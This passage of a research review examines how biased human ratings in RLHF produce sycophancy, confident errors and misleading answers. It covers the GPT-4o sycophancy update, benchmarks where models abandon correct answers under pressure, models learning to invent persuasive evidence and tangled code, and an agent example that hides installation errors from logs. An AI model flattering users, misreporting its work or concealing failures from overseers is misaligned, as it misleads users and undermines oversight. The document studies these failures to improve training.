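where u is an answer's rank, measured as the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny gap in reward does as much damage as a large one if it is consistent. If every flattering answer scores even slightly above every correction, the user gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. For a model that agrees 30% of the time, the rate of agreement is then 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% with four answers and 96% with nine.

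### From ratings to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the labeller bias as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

over all pairs, weighted by how often the model produces each answer. If the logistic model of choice describes raters correctly and there is plenty of data, B is equal to the mean reward gap. A positive B then means that at least weak training will increase sycophancy on that prompt.

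B can be negative even when raters prefer flattery in most comparisons. If nine in ten flattering answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%, flattery wins 54% of comparisons overall. But B is about −0.09, because it gives far more weight to a lopsided loss than to a narrow win. When the logistic model describes raters only roughly, B has to be large enough to outweigh the misfit. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, B must exceed about 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. A consistent 60% majority gives B = 0.41, which is above that threshold.

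As in the Great Wall example, raters may like an agreeable tone or share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They predict that models would be less sycophantic if someone else rated the answers, but nobody has tested this yet.

To measure how common the gap is, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

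That figure may not apply to the reward models companies use, which are often much larger than the ones tested (0.4 to 7 billion parameters). The instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer, and a reward model can score a warmer answer higher whatever it claims. A few questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, have no correct answer. The estimate also implies that on most prompts the reward models gave higher scores to answers that corrected the user.

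A second experiment supports the theory more directly. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. The same model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's own training, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. The reward model had opposite effects on mistake-repeating in the two settings, so the outcome also depends on the starting model and the mix of prompts. Claude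 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training contributed too.

In another test, the team asked a model for deliberately sycophantic answers to the hardest misconceptions and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096. This removed some sycophancy, but about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, whereas a judge that always favoured the truth would have left about 25%.

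### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

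The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

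A new signal could make a model more sycophantic even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 1 higher than corrections. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.2. If it has 60%, the reward favours agreement by 0.1, and more training makes the model more sycophantic. The ratings also come from the people whose beliefs are being affirmed or corrected, the situation that worries Shapira and colleagues most.

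OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on the same kind of approval as the thumbs data, so it was likely to reward the same fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users' reactions were positive. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

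The episode is the clearest public case of user approval pushing a product towards sycophancy. However, OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

### How sycophantic the models of late 2026 are

Whether a model gives way depends heavily on how long the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confidently wrong user who brought up a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. The user's question assumed a false fact in one set of conversations and a stereotype in the other. They counted a model as giving way if it asserted the user's claim outright.

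| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2–8% of questions where the model could not give the right answer in the first place, but lack of knowledge explains little of the rest. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position when the model gave way in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the correction was missing from the reply.

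Some models almost never give unwarranted agreement in single replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, about 3,300 messages designed to elicit it. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but many assistants now keep similar notes about their users.

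How a user disagrees also affects whether a model changes its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on short moral dilemmas. They compared each model's second answer after a user objected with its second answer when no one had objected. GPT-5 mini was 38 points more likely to change its verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more likely when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Neither kind of objection made Claude Opus 5 more likely to change its verdict. A single sycophancy score for each model would hide these differences.

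Huang and Zhang also found that a stated opinion changed models' verdicts far more often on dilemmas where their answers already varied between attempts. Across ten models, the effect was about 40 points larger on these dilemmas than on those where the model always gave the same verdict. This resembles the protection that confidence gives during training, but within a conversation. The protection is only partial, since in the models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from dilemmas where their verdicts had been consistent.

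*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's November 2026 article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

None of these studies shows how much of the behaviour comes from human ratings. Tang and colleagues tested versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, with and without further training. On stereotypes, the version without it gave way 8% of the time, compared with 44% and 62% for two versions with it. The comparison is weak evidence of what further training adds, because the version without it mostly repeated itself instead of engaging with the user.

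### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human feedback and more on explicit rules or AI judges. But AI judges can have the same bias if their instructions encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for them. The social harmony guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on guides that discouraged the same values. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

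Another option is to keep the human ratings and subtract a penalty, k, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

k = (1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−λk), which is just enough to bring m₁ down to m₀. In the example with a 60% majority, k is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the model still agrees 30% of the time no matter how strongly it is optimized. The resulting policy also stays as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. For example, among the corrections, those that raters liked best still gain the most.

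The guarantee is only that training won't increase sycophancy. A model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training will still do so afterwards, unless the developer chooses a larger penalty. Calculating a separate k for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. That prevents an increase on average, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

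They have not tested their version of the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Any such method needs a program that detects agreement, and a model under training may learn to evade detection, for instance by endorsing a belief through hints or selectively chosen facts.

The penalty does no harm when the user is right, provided that the developer applies it only to false beliefs. If she can't tell true beliefs from false ones and applies it to both, it can do severe harm. Suppose a user is right, the model agrees 70% of the time, and the reward is the same whether or not it agrees. With k = ln 1.5, training at λ = 5 would reduce agreement to 24%, and at λ = 10 to 4%, so the model would usually contradict users who are right. Even if the reward rightly favoured agreement by ln 1.5,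 the penalty would keep the rate at 70%, when without it training at λ = 5 would raise it to 95%. In two of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, raters strongly preferred agreement on valid factual claims, so penalising all agreement would erase much of what the ratings get right. They suggest instead checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data, and giving more weight to comparisons where users need correction.

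Developers would have to sort true beliefs from false ones very accurately. If 90% of users' stated beliefs are true, and 5% of true beliefs and 5% of false ones are mislabeled, about a third of the prompts that receive the penalty come from users who are right. Developers can probably label beliefs about well-documented facts more accurately than that. But when most raters share a misconception, the people who sort the prompts are likely to share it too, and they will mark the belief as true.

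## Raters who take a convincing answer for a correct one

Raters can choose a false answer even when they aren't looking for one that agrees with them. Checking a claim takes much longer than noticing that an answer sounds fluent, thorough and confident, so raters who are short of time tend to judge by those qualities. If those qualities earn reward, a model can raise its score by showing more of them, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

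### Confident errors are harder to notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of this effect. One group of paid workers scored news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal to do the task. Refusals lowered the quality score most. False statements and statements that misreported the source material lowered it much less.

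The workers' error marks were also unreliable. As an attention check, the researchers paired some texts with the wrong prompt. The mismatch makes a text less relevant but no less accurate. Workers still reported more factual errors in these texts, probably because a poor first impression affected how they judged the details.

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either with authority or with caution, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Workers generally missed factual errors, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in hesitant ones. They thought the hesitant texts contained more factual errors than ordinary texts, but by the researchers' count they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.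 The researchers' labels are the study's only estimate of the truth, but they are not a neutral standard, since the same people designed the experiment.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. That alone doesn't show a bias, because good answers may justifiably sound confident. Trusting confident answers would be sensible if models sounded sure only when they had reason to be, but *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of just 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and a measure of the model's internal certainty.

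### Reward models that disagree with people

A reward model does not simply copy preferences like these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many general statements instead of a few specific ones.

Ordinary ratings can't isolate the effect of a feature because longer answers, for example, are often also more complete. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each answer to add one feature and change nothing else. Rewriting also makes small accidental changes, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. In an example from the jargon test, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure is paired with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For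 each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the human preference.

Across the five features, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% expected from random choice. Some of this disagreement comes from the small panels. If 70% of people prefer one answer, most of a three-person panel will prefer the other about 22% of the time, so even a model that always matched the wider public would often conflict with the panel.

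Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four of their reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

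One of two possible explanations for why a reward model disagrees with most people is that it may have exaggerated a slight leaning in the ratings. A 54.4% share of wins corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. But a reward model picks the higher-scoring answer however small the gap, so if it gives a bonus of 0.18 for jargon and two answers are otherwise equal, it will choose the one with jargon every time. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so it keeps the full exaggeration.

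The reward model may also have acquired a preference for jargon that the raters never had. People who know a subject tend to use its technical terms, so a rater who rewards expertise will often choose answers with jargon, even if she dislikes the jargon itself. A reward model can then learn from her choices to reward jargon. This would fit the finding that people liked jargon less when it was the only difference between two answers. The preference could also have come from comparisons made by other AI models, or from the language model that the reward model started from.

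Human error may limit what can be learned from ratings more for lists than for jargon and vagueness. People judged jargon and vagueness better than the reward models did, so a developer could improve the reward model with more human ratings that isolate each feature. On lists, the reward model mostly reproduced what people like. If that preference is a mistake, more ratings of the same kind will only reinforce it.

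### A few hundred comparisons are enough

Very little data can give a reward model a strong bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed every one with an answer that used the format they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of comparisons in which an answer with the format beat the same answer without it. The table shows the share of test pairs, identical except for the format, in which the reward model chose the formatted version.

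| Biased comparisons added | Chooses the list | Chooses the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 77.5% | 88% |

The result is less surprising given that the added comparisons always favoured the format and the others contained no evidence about it. A few hundred careless ratings would probably do less harm in a dataset where lists win and lose thousands of comparisons. The danger is greatest for features that are rare in the data, because a few raters with the same habit could supply most of the evidence about them.

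In public data, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers with a more affirmative tone and more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not, so a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may add biases to the data instead of removing them.

Further training then makes the formatting more common, as it does with agreement. Zhang and colleagues found the largest increases when the reward model scored the policy's newest answers throughout training. Formatting is the easiest way for a model to get a higher reward, because it can add bold text to almost any answer, while improving the content is hard.

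### Correcting the reward model

The simplest remedy is to delete every comparison that involves the suspect format. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists together, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad. They got better results by splitting the reward into a quality part and a format part during training, and penalising any correlation between the quality part and the format. The reward model then chose bold text in 50.5% of test pairs, down from 89%, and lists in 53%, down from 92.5%. Its accuracy on a standard test stayed about the same.

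Bharadwaj and colleagues tried adding data instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the losing answer to include the feature, and still labeled that answer the loser. Training on these examples reduced how often the reward model disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. On lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points, because the extra data taught the reward model to penalize these features more than people did.

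Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on school mathematics questions, where a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, against 171 for the concise correct ones and 184 for the incorrect ones. A reward model with no length bias would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was padded. An older model ranked the correct solution higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded, so they sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

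All five reward models also favoured wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers with a hedge. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank unhedged correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers last. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores will tend to drop its hedges, including justified ones.

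Their correction changes the reward model's internal calculations and needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over many hedged answers, subtract the average over direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

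corrected h = h − (p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the answer lies in the direction of hedging, so the corrected list lacks that information and the score can't depend on it. The same method works for length and, in some of the models, for an answer's position in a list of options. After the correction for hedging, each reward model still favoured direct answers on questions it got right, but favoured hedged ones on questions it got wrong. All the corrections together lowered the average score on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the length correction to choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics questions raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

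The method failed for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. The method also did not fix a tendency to reward text that resembles the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases are too entangled with useful information for such a simple fix. They did not train policies on the corrected rewards, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

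Each of these corrections requires a developer to name a feature and decide how it should affect the reward. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it is fairly easy to defend for features like hedging or padding. But an argument that is wrong but well made has no feature like these to remove.

### Does training teach models to mislead?

Training on approval could in principle make a model better at winning approval for wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports signs of this in a model's language after RLHF. The share of its answers that received the top rating rose to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

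*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people make more mistakes when judging such a model's work, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that would pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

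The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

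New raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. The main measure was the false approval rate, or how often raters accepted a wrong answer. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

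| Task and source of reward | False approvals before | After | All mistaken verdicts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first and last rows show the paper's main results, rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers. In the first row, raters ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

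The raters' comments suggest how the trained models persuaded them. Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and kept to one side more consistently. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

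Wen and colleagues ruled out laziness and a few gullible raters as explanations. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and most individual raters got worse at judging them. When the team trained models on the true answers instead of the imperfect reward, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. A detector that had caught deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on the models trained with the imperfect reward.

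### The re-examination

The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* at the same conference a year later. They had planned to build on the experiment. When they ran its code, they noticed that the trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions, and they investigated why.

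Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models never saw the passage. They scored the model's argument given only the question and the two options, so they couldn't check it against the text. The model that wrote the arguments saw only the opening of each passage during training, at most 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of an average of about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 87% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model in this position can't learn to be right more often, only to make its guesses sound good, and the reward model has no way to penalise it for that.

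The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that confused raters. Chandna and colleagues ran some smaller checks but did not repeat the training. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

They reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer texts. They also changed the instructions, for example by having the model reason before it answered. With these changes, the reward still rose, and accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%.

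A further run used the new model and instructions but again left out the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't improve, but the decline in its accuracy also depended on the older model or instructions.

The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate. They said real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer, and they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate this. They noted that the judge couldn't read the passage in earlier experiments on AI oversight either. They added that many developers cut texts short to save computing power, and that they had never instructed or directly rewarded a model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues answered that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing argument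 or a tool that verified quotations. They also objected that the original paper never explains the omission, though an appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage.

The critics have the better case on realism. The raters in the experiment had only three minutes with the passage, and the reward model had no access to it. The reading results show what happens when a model can't find the correct answer and its reward can't distinguish that answer from a wrong one. They are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model can often earn more reward by getting the answer right.

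The re-examination included no human raters, however, so the finding that people approved more of the original models' wrong answers still holds for those models. The programming result is weaker than it looked but has not been overturned. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions.

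Nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. The model is wrong 28% of the time, so if raters approved 70% of its errors, as they did after training in the original experiment, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong and approved. Before training, it was wrong 51% of the time. If raters approved 47% of those errors, as they did before training in the original experiment, about 24% of all its answers would be wrong and approved. Under these assumptions, raters would approve fewer wrong answers overall after training, even though each remaining error was harder to catch.

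### Errors that leave no trace

The dispute is partly about how much a rater can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, raters judge well, apart from the usual random noise, but see only part of what happened. They guess at the rest and compare answers by their expected value.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and a rater later reads a log of its work. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to a command. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

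Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because the user will discover it later at a bad moment. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and an attempt succeeds half the time. The rater believes that a silent log has a 20% chance of concealing a failure, so she values it at 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8, which is higher than the −2 for a visible error.

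| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tries and leaves errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1 | 2.6 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors, even though she would object if she knew. In this example, training favors hiding errors as long as she thinks that fewer than half of the logs that show no error come from failed runs. Collecting more ratings or giving her more time with the log doesn't help, because the log doesn't contain the evidence.

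The general result follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Here overestimation is the average amount by which the rater thinks too well of what happened, and underestimation is the average amount by which she thinks too badly of it. In the example, hiding errors has a true value of 1 and an overestimation of 1.6, which add up to 2.6. If the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. By the identity, it must then have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both.

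Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. Their definition covers false beliefs that arise because they earn reward, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. In the second outcome, overjustification, an agent wastes effort proving that it did a good job. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and a suspicious rater takes the empty log as a sign of laziness. The agent learns to print a long report, even though she would rather not read it. Some of the padding in chatbots' answers could have a similar origin, though nobody has shown this.

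The identity also applies to Wen and colleagues' experiment, if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The approval rate is then the accuracy, plus the share of answers that raters wrongly approve, minus the share that they wrongly reject. When approval rises and accuracy doesn't, raters must be making more errors in the model's favour or fewer errors against it. This is arithmetic, so it holds however realistic the experiment is. Only experiments can show how often approval rises more than accuracy in real training.

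A developer who knew exactly what raters believed about the things they couldn't see could sometimes correct for those beliefs, but in other cases this is impossible. In the installation example, the developer can learn from the ratings only that a silent log is worth −0.8 to the rater. Even if the developer knows that the rater assigns a 20% chance to a hidden failure, the −0.8 fits a rater who values hidden failures at −4 and skipped installations at 0. It also fits one who values them at 4 and −2, and an agent trained for that person would hide its failures. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF missed the best policy every time. A version that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

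Real raters don't hold precise beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer, so nobody could write down the full model that this correction needs. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the few things that matter to them. A developer could also combine a few ratings from people who inspect everything with many cheaper ratings from people who read only the log. Raters could also question the agent about what they can't see, but this would help only if the developer had some way of getting true answers from it.

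## Raters whose answers depend on who they are and how they are asked

Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. A rater who falls for a polished error at least has one, and would probably choose the same answer tomorrow. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little to do with each other. Many respondents seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and suggest that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

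Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers collect many such answers and train on them as if they were preferences. *Position* sorts ratings into four kinds.

| Kind of rating | Where it comes from | What they suggest doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
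| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a view that lasts | Train on it |

The boundaries between these kinds of answer are not sharp. In the classic evidence for constructed preferences, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is said to have a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. But a constructed preference can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. With β = 1, a 75% rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

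How much these unstable answers limit human feedback depends on whether they lean the same way. A rater with no view who picks at random adds only random error. But if she picks whichever answer came first, or reacts to an alarming word, other raters may do the same, which would bias the feedback.

### Asking the same question twice

A developer can look for unstable ratings by showing a rater the same item later, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, or asking several questions about the same value. These checks miss raters who are consistently wrong, such as one who always prefers flattery or one who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

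Ghafouri and colleagues applied two of the checks to existing data, including PRISM, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a rater's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a standard friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

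Those shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers only looked at contradictory ratings. They also called a rating a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases of small talk in that category. And they matched ratings without requiring the earlier conversation to be the same. One rater scored a "You're welcome" message at 100 and 50, which would make sense if it followed good advice in one conversation and poor advice in the other.

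The paper probably also overestimates how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but about half of those pairs were different replies to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores.

The second dataset gives a cleaner test of wording. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

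| What both prompts asked about | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Running a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Many people changed their scores for the app a lot, but the changes cancelled out. Only the reactor pair shows a large shift that adding more raters would not remove. One person scored its two versions 100 and 0. The version with the higher average mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged the two versions equivalent, but a rater could reasonably read sabotage into one and reckless engineering into the other.

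### Careless or merely different

The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Since nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, this result needed another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

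inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her scores picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They then split the raters at the median.

The steadier half gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the less steady half. Removing the less steady half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap, although the abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

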